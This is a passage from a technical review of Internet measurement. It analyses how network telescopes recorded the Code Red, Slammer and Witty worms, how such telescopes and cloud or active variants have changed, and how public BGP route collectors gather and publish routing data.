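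This broke the model's assumption of a constant K. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a talk for network operators, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues said that the worm followed the logistic curve for about the first 40 seconds. The curve fits the early data extremely well, but the probe rate then levels off abruptly, much earlier than it would if the worm had simply run out of victims.

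Slammer's published growth figures have the same problem as Code Red's. The first analysis gives an initial rate of about seven new victims a minute for each infected machine, and equates this with doubling every 8.5 seconds. In the logistic model, K = 7 per minute gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, and 8.5 seconds is roughly 1/K. A separate fit to early data, which Moore and colleagues show in the printed version of the main study, has K = 6.7 per minute, or doubling in 6.2 seconds. The probing rate can't show which doubling time is right, because the monitors could not count the victims accurately enough. At 4,000 scans a second, 8.5-second doubling implies about 88,000 vulnerable machines and 5.9-second doubling about 125,000.

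### Which instruments recorded Slammer

The most accurate early record of Slammer came from the University of Wisconsin's Advanced Internet Lab, which logged every packet sent to an otherwise unused network. Because the researchers knew the network's size and had a complete trace, they could scale its packet rate up to the whole Internet. A fault interrupted the collection about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the outbreak began, shortly before the worm reached its peak rate at around three minutes. The best record of Code Red also broke off close to that worm's peak.

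The other records covered longer periods but in less detail. Several sites supplied traffic samples or firewall logs from links that each served about 65,000 addresses, and the team used them to follow the worm over 12 hours. DShield, which gathers firewall and intrusion logs from volunteers, supplied counts of probes in two-second intervals. Some of these networks were in use, but hardly any normal traffic resembled Slammer's, so the researchers could still pick out the worm's packets.

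Together the monitors covered the equivalent of 1/2^14 of the IPv4 space, or about 262,000 addresses. The researchers considered this enough to follow the worm's behaviour and find most infected machines, but too little to find where it started. Nobody has identified the first infected machine. In their talk, Weaver and colleagues asked for more telescopes, ideally many small blocks adding up to a /8.

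### The faulty number generator

Slammer generated its targets with a linear congruential generator, a common way of producing random-looking numbers. It multiplies the last number by a constant a (unrelated to the infected share), adds a constant b and keeps the remainder after division by m:

x′ = (ax + b) mod m.

With well-chosen constants, the sequence visits every number from 0 to m − 1 before it repeats. Slammer's author evidently meant to use constants that Microsoft had popularised, with m = 2^32, which would have covered every IPv4 address. But the author mishandled the sign of b and used the wrong instruction to clear a processor register, so a leftover value also altered b. These mistakes made b always even.

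For example, with m = 16, a = 5 and b = 3, a sequence starting from 0 visits all 16 numbers before it returns to 0. If b = 4 instead, the numbers fall into separate loops. Starting from 0 gives 0, 4, 8, 12 and then 0 again, starting from 1 gives only 1 and 9, and starting from 3 gives only 3. All the numbers in a loop have the same remainder when divided by 4, so their last two binary digits are the same.

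Slammer's addresses fell into loops in the same way, some of them short. Each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since the machine had started, then probed only the addresses in the loop that contained the seed. Each loop contained either all of a /16 block or none of it. A copy whose loop contained no monitored addresses could never send a packet to a monitor.

Estimates of the total probing rate were still sound. A random seed falls in a loop of L addresses with probability L/2^32, and a copy in that loop sends 1/L of its probes to each address in it. The product is 1/2^32 whatever the loop's length, so any given address receives on average the same share of a copy's probes as it would from a perfect generator. Across many copies with varied seeds, every address should therefore receive about the same number of probes, and n/p still estimates how many the worm sent. The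 team accepted a small risk that their networks received more or fewer than average.

The monitors recorded Slammer from 74,856 distinct addresses in the first 30 minutes, but the true number of infected machines is certainly higher. With earlier worms, one large network could eventually record probes from nearly every infected machine. For Slammer, researchers would have needed a monitor in every loop of the worm's random number generator, for each value of the increment b that different versions of the database software produced. Shannon and Moore later estimated that about 100,000 machines were infected, and called that estimate conservative.

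The researchers also couldn't tell when each machine caught the worm, only when it first probed a monitor. They therefore inferred from the scanning rate that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. This seems reasonable, because 55 million random probes a second would have reached 90% of all addresses in about three minutes if they had all arrived. Ten minutes allows plenty of time for losses on congested links.

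### The filters

Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were dropping all UDP packets addressed to port 1434, which the worm used, at their routers or firewalls. But Weaver and colleagues say that a substantial response began only after two to three hours. By either account, the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the filters were in place.

The filters did reduce the damage from traffic. Slammer did not alter files on the machines it infected, but a few of those machines could fill a site's whole Internet connection or crash its switches and routers. Bank of America lost part of its cash machine network, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. The traffic also disturbed routing between networks.

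Slammer was unusually easy to filter because its packets were all alike and few important services used port 1434. If it had attacked web servers, a filter on port 80 would also have blocked legitimate visitors, and might have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues also point out that the worm was conspicuous because it kept scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes and gone dormant, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

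### How much warning a telescope could give

Suppose a worm starts on one machine and grows exponentially. At time t there are e^(t/τ) infected machines, where τ = doubling time / ln 2. Each sends r probes a second, and a telescope receives a fraction p of them, so packets arrive at a rate p r e^(t/τ). Adding these up from the start gives the expected number received by time t:

p r τ (e^(t/τ) − 1).

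The table applies this to both worms, using the published doubling times and about 10 probes a second for Code Red. The last row gives the time each worm would take to spread from one machine to 359,000 for Code Red (about 18 doublings) or 75,000 for Slammer (about 16) if the number of infected machines kept doubling at the same rate.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Probes a second from each machine | 10 | 4,000 |
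| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| First packet expected at a /8 | 25 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| First packet expected at a /16 | 59 minutes | 10 seconds |
| First packet expected at a /24 | 5.6 hours | 72 seconds |
| Time from one machine to the recorded total | 11 hours | 2.3 minutes |

The fitted values of K imply shorter doubling times. With those, the last row becomes about 7 hours for Code Red and 1.6 minutes for Slammer, and the first Slammer packet should reach the /24 after 53 seconds.

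Even a /24, with 256 addresses, could expect a Slammer packet when about 340 machines were infected, under 0.5% of the final count. An operator who set the alarm threshold at 25 packets would wait about 43 seconds at a /16, by which time about 34 machines would be infected. At a /24 the wait would be nearly two minutes, and in practice longer, because congestion was already slowing the worm. The figures for the first few dozen copies are only averages, because a given /16 might lie outside every loop of addresses those copies were scanning.

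A good telescope could therefore have detected Slammer in time, but people could not have responded fast enough. An alarm at 43 seconds would have left them one to two minutes to recognise the packet as a worm, work out a filter and persuade thousands of other networks to install it. Weaver and colleagues estimated that defenders had "30 seconds to 1 minute to do something". With Code Red, a /16 would have received its 25th packet with at least four hours to spare.

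### How fast containment has to be

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to test how quickly a defence must act to contain a worm. They modelled their standard case on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected one. They defined reaction time as the time from detecting an infection to having the defence running. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged a defence by how many machines it kept safe for 24 hours in 95% of runs, because a worm that happens to find victims early grows much faster than average. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but 80% or more in the fastest runs.

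The simulations compared two defences. In the first, every network blocks traffic from addresses known to have the worm. This held infections below 1% only if each newly infected machine went on the blocklist within 20 minutes. An infected machine takes 2^32/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. If it is blocked sooner, the average machine infects less than one other and the outbreak dies out. The second defence blocks packets whose content matches the worm. One description of the content stops every copy, so the defenders had up to two hours.

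Faster worms leave less time to react. At 100 probes a second, defenders had to start blocking addresses within 3 minutes or filtering content within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. The study didn't simulate Slammer, but its results can be scaled because a worm's speed in this model depends only on the probing rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. For Slammer's first minute, this product was about 83 times Code Red's, so Code Red's time limits shrink to about 14 seconds for address blocking and a minute and a half for content filtering.

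These numbers are optimistic because they assume that every network takes part and learns of the worm at the same instant. To simulate partial participation, the researchers needed to know which networks lie between any two machines. They computed the shortest paths among the 11,582 autonomous systems in a routing table for 19 July 2001 from Route Views, a public route collector. With a two-hour reaction time and content filters at the customer networks of 75% of autonomous systems, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept the infected share below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them.

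Even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm sending 100 probes a second, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread over the remaining 1%.

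## What network telescopes miss, and how they have changed

Code Red and Slammer tried addresses more or less at random, so a telescope received a predictable share of their probes. That share differs for worms that pick their targets in other ways, though an operator can sometimes correct for the difference. But a worm that contacts only machines it already knows about sends nothing to unused addresses, so the operator has no data to correct.

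### Worms that choose their targets

Paxson (2005), in the talk *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, described several designs that would spread faster than random scanning. In one, the worm carries a hit list of vulnerable machines compiled in advance. If the list covers about 1% of the vulnerable machines, the worm skips its slow early phase and then scans as usual. If it covers all of them, copies of the worm can divide the list among themselves, and Paxson estimated that they could infect a million machines in under two seconds.

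A short list gives defenders less time, but the telescope can still detect the worm. If Code Red had started with a list of 1% of the vulnerable machines, or about 3,600, and each had sent 10 probes a second, a /8 telescope would have received 140 packets a second as soon as they began scanning, and n/p would have worked normally. But at the fitted growth rate, the worm would have infected half of the vulnerable machines in about two and a half hours instead of seven. With a complete list, the telescope receives nothing, because every address on the list belongs to a real machine. The attacker may have scanned the Internet beforehand to compile the list, but that scan would probably look like any other to a telescope operator.

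Local scanning makes a telescope's estimate of a worm's total traffic too low. Code Red II sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address, so an operator who multiplies a /8's packet count by 256 recovers roughly an eighth of the total. A machine sending 10 probes a second takes 3.4 minutes on average to reach the telescope, instead of the 25.6 seconds it would take if every probe were random. An operator who has read the worm's code can correct both figures.

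Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, also spread by email, through shared network folders, through web pages it altered on infected servers, and through back doors that Code Red II had left. A machine infected by email still started scanning, so a telescope could count that machine, but its data did not show how the worm had got in.

Other worms do not need to scan. Paxson's examples include a worm that uses a search engine to find sites running a vulnerable program, and one that reads its next targets from the address books and configuration files of the machines it infects. A third kind spreads only over ordinary connections, infecting the servers that a browser visits and then the browsers that visit those servers. A worm that spreads through chat contacts or infected software packages does not need to scan either, because the contact list or the package's users supply the targets.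 For all of these worms, p is zero no matter how large the telescope is. Paxson suggested looking instead for unusual content that many machines send to many others, but that requires monitors on networks in use.

### Counting machines

Even when a worm scans at random, a telescope counts addresses, not machines. Code Red's totals showed how much the two counts can differ when addresses are reassigned or shared. Counting over short periods limits the error from reassignment but not from sharing.

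Forged source addresses can distort the count far more. Degen and colleagues found two bursts of packets with forged addresses aimed at the San Diego telescope during one week in April 2025. At their peaks, the bursts raised the number of distinct sources in five minutes to 79 times and 18 times the average. The team removed both bursts and looked for others that exceeded twice the average, but that check would miss a low, steady level of forgery.

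Counting /24 blocks of addresses can be steadier than counting single addresses, because the count doesn't change when a machine gets a new address in the same block. CAIDA (2026), in its annual report for 2025, says that this simple count was enough to detect the outbreak of Crackonosh, the botnet whose probing rate was used earlier to check the formulas.

### Senders who avoid a telescope

The San Diego telescope has operated for over two decades, and anyone who reads the research can find its addresses. Some senders seem to avoid it. For blocks of equal size, Degen and colleagues found at least 19.9% fewer sources per address at San Diego than at Merit's telescope or at a newer one run by SURF, the Dutch research network. In a /24, the median was 12.5 sources per address per hour at San Diego and about 28.5 at the other two.

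A host count from San Diego may therefore be low by a fifth or more, and the telescope's own data would not show the shortfall. The comparison is an imperfect measure of evasion, since parts of the San Diego space have been in use and the mix of traffic differs. But avoidance is far from universal. Between 35% and 39% of the sources that reached a /16 in any of the three telescopes during an hour reached a /16 in all three. If those senders chose addresses at random, they needed to send about 74 packets a second to have a 95% chance of reaching all three within the hour.

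### IPv6

At Slammer's peak, all its copies together sent 55 million probes a second. At that rate, trying every address in one ordinary IPv6 subnet, which holds 2^64 addresses, would take more than 10,000 years, and the whole IPv6 space is 2^64 times larger. A worm that guessed IPv6 addresses at random would essentially never find a victim, so a telescope would not detect its stray packets either.

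IPv6 scanners instead use lists of addresses that they compile from public data, so researchers who want to study them have to get their own addresses onto those lists. Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, did so inside an Internet provider's working network. They announced prefixes over BGP, added addresses to the lists scanners use, obtained security certificates (which appear in public logs) and ran honeypots, decoy systems that record how others contact or attack them. In ten months they collected over 600 million packets from 1,900 autonomous systems, the largest such collection for IPv6. The San Diego telescope receives that many IPv4 packets in about ten minutes.

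The formula n/p doesn't apply to such a collection because the senders picked addresses that the researchers had advertised. The number of packets depends on how effective the advertising was, and there is no known fraction to divide by.

### How much one trace can yield: the Witty worm

When senders do choose addresses at random, an analyst who has their code can learn far more than totals from a telescope. The best example is the Witty worm, which began spreading at 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004. It exploited a flaw in security products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), fitted in one UDP packet, and infected about 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) studied it in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, using recordings from two /8 telescopes, at San Diego and the University of Wisconsin.

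Witty seeded its random number generator with the number of milliseconds since the machine had started, then sent 20,000 copies of itself. Next it picked a disk number from 0 to 7. If that disk existed, the worm overwrote a random block on it and started again with a new seed. If not, it sent another 20,000 copies without reseeding, then picked another disk number.

The generator was of the same type as Slammer's, but with correct constants:

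x′ = (214,013x + 2,531,011) mod 2^32.

Anyone who knows one complete value of x can calculate every later and earlier value, but no packet contained a complete value. Witty built the destination address from the top 16 bits of two consecutive values. It took the destination port from the top 16 bits of a third value and the packet's size from the top 9 bits of a fourth.

To recover the first number, the researchers tried all 65,536 possibilities for its missing lower half. For each, they computed the next two numbers and compared them with the rest of the address and the port. On average, about two candidates passed the first comparison, and exactly one passed both. A single packet was therefore enough to work out the state of the sending machine's generator.

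From two packets sent by one machine, the researchers could count how many numbers its generator had produced between them. Dividing that count by four gave the number of packets sent, and dividing the number of packets by the elapsed time gave the sending rate, without using n/p. About half the machines had connections of 100 megabits a second, and a quarter had connections of 10.

The researchers then used these rates to check the telescope itself. Multiplying the San Diego packet count by 256 gave matching rates for the first ten minutes, but then the worm filled the telescope's 100-megabit-a-second connection with about 11,000 packets a second. For most of the outbreak, the usual estimate was therefore about 30% too low, even for the best-connected machines. An operator without the generator's sequence would have known that the link was full but not how many packets were missing. The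 corrected total for the worm was about four million packets a second.

The two telescopes' estimates also disagreed. Kumar and colleagues compared estimates for fast senders in 900 domains, after correcting for the full link, and found that they agreed within 5% in only 29. San Diego received more from American universities because it was connected to the research network Internet2, while Wisconsin received more from commercial networks. When an event is big enough to congest the Internet, a telescope's location affects its count even if the senders choose addresses perfectly at random.

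Running Witty's address generator through its full cycle showed that it could never produce 431,554,560 addresses, about 10% of IPv4, and that it produced the same number of other addresses twice. The missing addresses were spread fairly evenly, so a /8 should still have received close to 1/256 of the probes. Yet the worm never tried 404 of the 12,451 infected addresses. Twelve of these appeared within ten seconds of the start, which strongly suggests a hit list. Others probably belonged to machines that monitored a network link and were infected by packets addressed to other machines on it, or to machines that shared or changed addresses.

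One source did not follow the sequence. It sent packets of a single size, and only to addresses whose last two numbers repeated the first two. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was running a separate launch program and was very probably the machine the attacker used to release the worm. They gave its address, at a European Internet provider, to law enforcement.

They could also tell when a machine had last started. Choosing a disk used one extra random number. If the gap in the random number sequence between two packets was one more than a multiple of four, the worm had tried and failed to open a disk. A complete break in the sequence marked a new seed. Counting back in steps of 20,000 packets narrowed each seed to a range, often with hundreds or thousands of candidates. The true seeds were clock readings in milliseconds, so two seeds taken a minute apart had to differ by about 60,000.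 Only one set of candidates fit that spacing.

The method worked for 784 machines. The researchers noticed a cluster that had all restarted 29 days earlier, which led them to 135 infected machines at one US military installation. Of these, 110 had appeared within ten seconds of the worm's release, too quickly for random scanning to have found them, so the attacker must have had their addresses. The researchers also speculated, on much thinner evidence, that the attacker was an insider at ISS.

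The disk attempts showed how many disks a machine had. Of 100 machines examined, 52 had one, 32 had two, and none had more than five. Knowing every packet a machine had sent also let researchers look for which machine had infected which. There was about a 1% chance that two machines would probe the same address within ten seconds, so a probe sent shortly before a new victim appeared was probably the one that infected it.

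The method depended on having the worm's code and on its author's choice of random-number generator. A cryptographic generator with a well-chosen key would have defeated it. But Kumar and colleagues looked at ten common programs for flooding attacks and found that six used simple generators with weak seeds, while the other four used none.

### The shrinking supply of unused addresses

Regional registries have run out of new IPv4 blocks, so an organisation that needs addresses has to buy or lease them. An idle block, which once cost its owner almost nothing to leave empty, now has a market value. The San Diego telescope uses space that belongs to Amateur Radio Digital Communications (ARDC), an amateur radio organisation. The telescope now consists of a /9 and a /10 with some blocks cut out, about a third smaller than in 2013, and Kempen and colleagues attribute the reduction to resale and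 internal demand. Merit's telescope has shrunk by 96%, to 476,000 addresses.

The losses most affect the observations that are hardest to make. Degen and colleagues measured how long each telescope took to receive traffic from 10% of all routed autonomous systems. San Diego took five minutes, Merit two hours and SURF twelve hours. Merit's largest block recorded about 13% of the attack victims that San Diego's /9 did, but that is four times its share of the addresses.

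The volume of traffic reaching the San Diego telescope rose a thousandfold between 2002 and 2022, even though its address space has shrunk, and CAIDA acknowledges that its equipment sometimes drops packets. CAIDA's project plan, *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, set June 2026 as the target for moving packet capture to a new system, after testing it alongside the old one during traffic surges.

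Some newer designs don't need a reserved block of addresses. When a router can't deliver a packet, it often returns an error message that quotes the start of the packet. According to the annual report, researchers used such messages in working networks to identify more than 120,000 scanners in 30 days, without inspecting users' traffic.

### Telescopes in the cloud

Researchers can also rent addresses. In April 2025, Kempen and colleagues monitored 336 cloud addresses, each with its own virtual machine, which cost about $79 a day at list prices. At that rate, a /16 would cost over $15,000 a day.

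Cloud companies pass rented addresses from one customer to the next, so some of the packets were meant for previous customers. Over the measurement period, traffic fell from about 1,000 packets per address to under 800, which is consistent with old connections ending. A telescope on unused address space has less of this problem.

The cloud addresses attracted different scanners. Those that appeared only there most often targeted ports for encrypted web and mail services, while Telnet, an old remote-login service common on household devices, was the most common target at San Diego and SURF. About 83% of the scanners that reached the cloud addresses came from hosting companies, compared with 40% at San Diego. Some sources contacted addresses at some cloud companies but not others. Two regions of the same company on different continents often shared more sources than two companies in the same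 city.

Only 0.6% of the 941,000 scanners the team identified appeared at all three of its telescopes (San Diego, SURF and the cloud). The cloud telescope's small size probably explains most of this. A random scanner would need to send about 142,000 packets a second to hit 10 of its 336 addresses within 15 minutes, which was the threshold for counting it. The differences in ports and origins are better evidence of deliberate targeting than the small overlap is.

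### Telescopes that answer

A telescope that never replies receives only a TCP sender's opening request, so it could not distinguish Code Red from Code Red II. If an active telescope acknowledges the request, the sender then transmits its first data, which usually shows the purpose of the connection. A honeypot goes further by imitating a whole service. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, from March 2026, applies the active telescope approach to attacks on software that runs websites.

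*Holoscope* (Sordello, Mellia and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs both silent addresses and honeypots across ten organisations, mostly Italian and Brazilian universities and research networks, plus Microsoft's cloud. The platform has 11,520 addresses, 71% of them in a single Brazilian /19. Each organisation connects a sensor to a central server over an encrypted link. The sensors cannot reach one another, so an attacker who takes over one cannot use it to get into the rest. The software blocks all outgoing packets from the silent addresses and limits how fast the honeypots can reply, so that nobody can use them to flood a third party.

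To test how answering affects traffic, the platform's team had 16 addresses in Turin and 16 in Microsoft's cloud complete TCP connections in August 2025. Daily traffic per address rose from around 10,000 flows (exchanges between one pair of addresses and ports) to more than 100,000 at the peak, and Turin received about twice as much as the cloud. In Turin, 30% of the opening requests were for port 179, which BGP uses, compared with 10% in the cloud. Senders evidently come back to an address that replies, so an operator who applied n/p to a sensor that replies could overestimate the Internet-wide total about tenfold.

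Traffic also varies among Holoscope's silent sensors. Most /24 blocks received between 1.3 and 6.3 million packets a day, but one in Brescia received 18 million, many of them replies from attack victims. Its addresses resemble the 192.168 range that home networks use, and the team suspects that senders pick such lookalike addresses by mistake or on purpose.

| Telescope | Addresses | Packets a day | Particular strength |
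|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 10.9 million | 88 billion | Attack victims, slow random scans, small source networks |
| Merit | 476,000 | 4.7 billion | Larger attacks, persistent scans |
| SURF | 66,300 | 600 million | Scanners that skip better-known blocks |
| Holoscope | 11,520 | 1.3 to 18 million per /24 | Differences between sites, behaviour after a reply |
| Cloud (Kempen and colleagues) | 336 | 5.7 million | Scans aimed at cloud customers |

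The daily figures for San Diego, Merit and SURF scale up seven one-hour samples from April 2025.

### Who pays, and who may use the data

Public research grants pay for most of this. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded the San Diego telescope repeatedly. The Department of Homeland Security, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and ARDC, which owns the addresses, have also supported it. CAIDA's *Historical and Near-Real-Time UCSD Network Telescope Traffic Dataset* explains that after one NSF project ended in 2021, the agency expected users' contributions to sustain the service. NSF still funds parts of it. It is also funding CAIDA's *Internet Voyager for Gathering Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a network of IPv4 and IPv6 telescopes and honeypots due to run until September 2028. NSF has awarded Merit $545,269, according to its *SCOPE-X Optimizing Merit's Network Telescope for High-Quality Large-Scale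 Datasets*. The European Union's recovery fund finances Holoscope through the Italian government.

The San Diego telescope collects more than 3 terabytes of raw traffic a day. CAIDA keeps the latest 14 days online and older recordings, which go back to 2008, on tape. Academic researchers in the United States, and foreign ones vetted by CAIDA, use the data for free, while companies pay for a licence. Users run their own programs on CAIDA's machines and can't download packets with the addresses intact. Those machines are at capacity, so CAIDA has begun moving some researchers' work to a university supercomputer.

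Holoscope's software is open to anyone, but its traffic recordings require a non-disclosure agreement. Other projects share data on easier terms. Kapitanski and Mirkovic's LightScope turns machines in ordinary use into telescopes and honeypots. Its *IMC 2026 Dataset* (2026) contains 27 gigabytes of data covering two months and is free to anyone who registers an email address and an institution.

Running such a service also takes staff. CAIDA went almost a year without a data administrator after retirements and departures, and in its report for 2025 it could only briefly describe who had used its data.

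## How public route collectors gather routing data

A route collector needs hardly any addresses, whereas a telescope needs a large idle block, which now has a market price. Because a collector forwards no traffic, it can run on modest hardware. RouteViews, the oldest public collection project, asks hosts for a virtual machine with four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, plus a connection of about 10 megabits a second, according to Smith's *The RouteViews Project* (2026). It is harder to get the cooperation of network operators, who have to configure their own routers to feed the collector.

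### The platforms

RouteViews began in 1995, when operators wanted to see how their announcements looked from outside their own networks. In *RouteViews Futures*, Meyer recalls that it started with a single BGP session, which another engineer, Randy Bush, gave him from a router at a California exchange. More networks joined, researchers asked for the data, and the University of Oregon project has kept an archive since 1997. RouteViews had 55 collectors in June 2026, according to Paeps's *The RouteViews Project* (2026).

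RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, has run the Routing Information Service (RIS) since 1999. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports exchange points, has collectors in the most locations. A team led from the University of Strasbourg opened bgproutes.io, the newest of the four, around late 2024. It combines the older platforms' feeds with its own sessions, which came from about 100 networks by spring 2026.

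| Platform | Began | Collectors | Saves its full table | Starts a new update file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteViews | 1995 | 55 | Every 2 hours | Every 15 minutes |
| RIS | 1999 | 23 | Every 8 hours | Every 5 minutes |
| Packet Clearing House | 1997 | At more than 225 exchange points | Once a day | Every minute |
| bgproutes.io | About late 2024 | Remote sessions and other platforms' feeds | Users query a database | Users query a database |

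The RIS figures come from RIPE NCC's *Route collectors* and *Route Collection Raw Data*, and those for the third platform come from Packet Clearing House's *BGP Routing Data*.

### From a volunteer's router to a public file

In the earlier example, AS64500 announces 192.0.2.0/24 and the announcement reaches AS64502 through AS64501. To contribute routing data, the operator of AS64502 sets up a BGP session between one of its routers and a collector. The router treats the collector like any other neighbour and sends it the route. The collector puts the path 64502 64501 64500 in its table and stores the message with the time it arrived.

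RouteViews announces no prefixes to the networks that send it routes, so no router has a reason to forward traffic through its collectors. RIS announces and withdraws only a few test prefixes, called beacons, at fixed times. RIPE NCC studies other networks' responses to learn how routing changes spread.

Most collectors are at Internet exchange points, where many networks connect to one another over shared equipment, so one machine can open sessions with many of them. A network that isn't at a suitable exchange can use a multi-hop session, which crosses the Internet to a distant collector. In a presentation on RouteViews, Teach noted a drawback of these sessions, which is that they depend on the same routing they are supposed to record. A routing fault can therefore interrupt the session that would have recorded it.

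Several delays occur before the public can see a route. An announcement takes time to spread from network to network, so *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms* (Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues, 2024) treats messages up to 100 seconds apart as possible reports of one event. If a contributor's router fails without closing its session, a RIS collector drops the session after 180 seconds without a message, and the loss of that router's routes can look like a real withdrawal.

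The next delay occurs because each message is held until its update file is complete, for an average of 7.5 minutes at RouteViews, 2.5 minutes at RIS and half a minute at Packet Clearing House. The platform then has to copy the file to its archive.

To find out which routes a contributor was using at 13:07, researchers need both kinds of file. They load the last table saved before then and apply the updates up to 13:07 in order. This takes five update files if a RouteViews collector saved its table at 12:00, and 62 if a RIS collector last saved its table at 08:00.

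People who need the data sooner can subscribe to a live feed. RIS Live passes on messages in near real time, and RouteViews runs a similar stream. The software that produces the feeds and files can fail while the collectors keep recording data. On 14 February 2026, a processing fault cut off several contributors from the live feed of the RIS collectors in Vienna and Stockholm and stopped both collectors from producing files, although both kept collecting throughout. By the time engineers posted the first notice, the newest files were about eight and nine hours old, judging by the file names in RIPE NCC's *RIS RRC05 and RRC07* (2026).

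### What counts as a vantage point

Published totals for the platforms differ, mostly because they count different things. RouteViews counts sessions. In January 2026 it had 883 sessions that supplied full routes, from 277 autonomous systems, according to *All the new things* (2026), a review on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. That is about three sessions per network, because a contributor uses separate sessions for IPv4 and IPv6 and may connect to RouteViews at several exchanges.

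Alfroy and colleagues also count contributors that send only some of their routes. In December 2023, they found 1,537 vantage points in 816 networks at RIS and 1,130 in 337 networks at RouteViews, or 2,667 in all. Holterbach gives a combined total of about 1,500 routers in a 2026 presentation, *How bgproutes.io supports latest technologies such as RPKI ROV, ASPA, and BMP*. The lower figure probably counts each router once, even if it has several sessions.

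bgproutes.io has more than 5,000 vantage points, most of which come from other platforms. Of its 111 vantage points in Switzerland, for example, RIS supplies 89, RouteViews three, and the platform's own contributors 19. Some contributors also pass on what each of their neighbours sent them, and bgproutes.io counts every such neighbour as a separate vantage point. APNIC's *bgproutes.io* (2026) reports more than 300 vantage points from ten such contributors. The 5,000 are therefore not comparable with the 1,500, and the number of distinct contributing networks is a better guide to coverage than either.

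### What the collectors miss

According to Alfroy and colleagues, only 1.1% of about 74,000 autonomous systems feed RIS or RouteViews. The 816 networks that feed RIS make up 1.1% on their own, so the combined share must be a little higher unless almost every RouteViews contributor also feeds RIS, but it can't exceed 1.6%. The share is 5.9% among the 11,832 networks that have customers of their own. Both platforms have kept adding contributors for two decades, but the Internet has grown just as fast, so the share has hardly changed.

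Collectors need many contributors because a router passes on only its chosen route to each prefix, and commercial policy limits which networks receive that route. Suppose two regional providers, X and Y, connect directly and charge each other nothing. X announces Y's prefixes to its own customers, because they pay X to carry their traffic. It doesn't announce them to the larger provider from which it buys service, because it would then carry that provider's traffic to Y without payment. A collector fed by the larger provider therefore receives no routes that reveal the link between X and Y.

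Much of the Internet's traffic now travels over direct links between networks, as content companies and cloud providers place their servers close to users and connect to the networks there. APNIC's *RouteViews Peering Policy updated* (2025) explains that information about these links doesn't reach the big providers, so a collector has to get it from the networks involved.

Alfroy and colleagues simulated the Internet to estimate how much collectors miss. When a random 1% of networks sent their routes to a collector, the collected routes included 16% of the direct links between networks of similar rank (the median of ten artificial Internets), and 12% in a trimmed copy of the real Internet. The routes were enough to locate only 10% of the failures on such links, and some hijacks reached no contributing network. When half of all networks contributed, the routes included 90% of the links and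 were enough to locate 95% of the failures.

These percentages are only a rough guide because the simulated Internets had at most 6,000 networks, each with a single router, and real contributors are not a random sample. But the team found separate evidence of large gaps when it compared the two public platforms, RIS and RouteViews, with bgp.tools, a private service that collects from about 1,000 routers. bgp.tools had 192,000 links between networks that the public platforms lacked, and it lacked 401,000 that they had.

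The contributors are also unevenly spread. Fourteen of the 23 RIS collectors are in Europe and one is in Africa. CGTF (2024), the group behind the smaller platform BGPWatch, lists Europe first among the regions where the established platforms have most of their vantage points.

RIPE NCC has tried to correct this by choosing contributors more carefully. Aben's *Two Years of Selective Peering with RIS* measures success by counting the networks between a prefix's origin and the nearest point where RIS receives its routes, because each network along the way can hide alternative routes. In 2022 the world average was a little over 2.5 steps. After RIPE NCC sought out contributors in or near the countries furthest away, the distance fell for all of them by 2023, though Iraq was still quite remote.

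It also tried to cover the largest networks, known as Tier 1, which reach the whole Internet without buying service from anyone. Nearly all of them agreed to contribute. The main exception was Verizon. RIS received about 223,000 IPv4 prefixes through it, compared with about 920,000 through most of the others. The Tier 1 data gives a fuller record of the Internet's core but reveals little about direct links elsewhere.

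### Duplicates and noise

Although the collectors miss a lot, most of what they store is repetition. One change in a well-connected part of the Internet can cause hundreds of contributors to each send a message. Alfroy and colleagues took an hour of updates from September 2023 and called an update redundant if another concerned the same prefix within 100 seconds. By that definition, 97% were redundant. The figure fell to 77% when they also required the new links in the update's path to appear in the other update, and to 70% with a similar condition on the labels that operators attach to routes.

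Whole feeds also overlap. In a typical random sample of 100 vantage points, 70 shared more than 90% of their updates with another vantage point in the sample under the loosest definition of a match, and 22 did under the strictest. The overlap has some value because it shows which networks received a route, and so how far it spread.

Some of the repetition in routing data is not useful. APNIC's *Noisy routers* (2026) summarises a study of 2.6 trillion updates that RouteViews collected from 2012 to early 2025. The busiest 5% of feeds, about 16 on an average day, sent 56% of the updates. In a day, one network sent 2.93 billion updates, or about 34,000 a second, while another sent 307.

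Much of this traffic repeats an announcement that hasn't changed. The researchers traced 841 prefixes that a collector in Perth received extremely often in December 2021, and about 99% of the prefixes that were noisy there or at one IPv6 collector were stable everywhere else. The likely cause is therefore a faulty or badly configured router along a particular path rather than the network that owns the prefix. In *Noisy Routers*, a later presentation of the same work, Jaw (2026) reported that Perth alone had recorded 74 billion updates in November 2021, about 3% of the total for all collectors over 13 years. The number of updates is thus an imperfect measure of how unstable the Internet is, because it partly reflects a handful of broken routers.

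### Keeping everything or covering more

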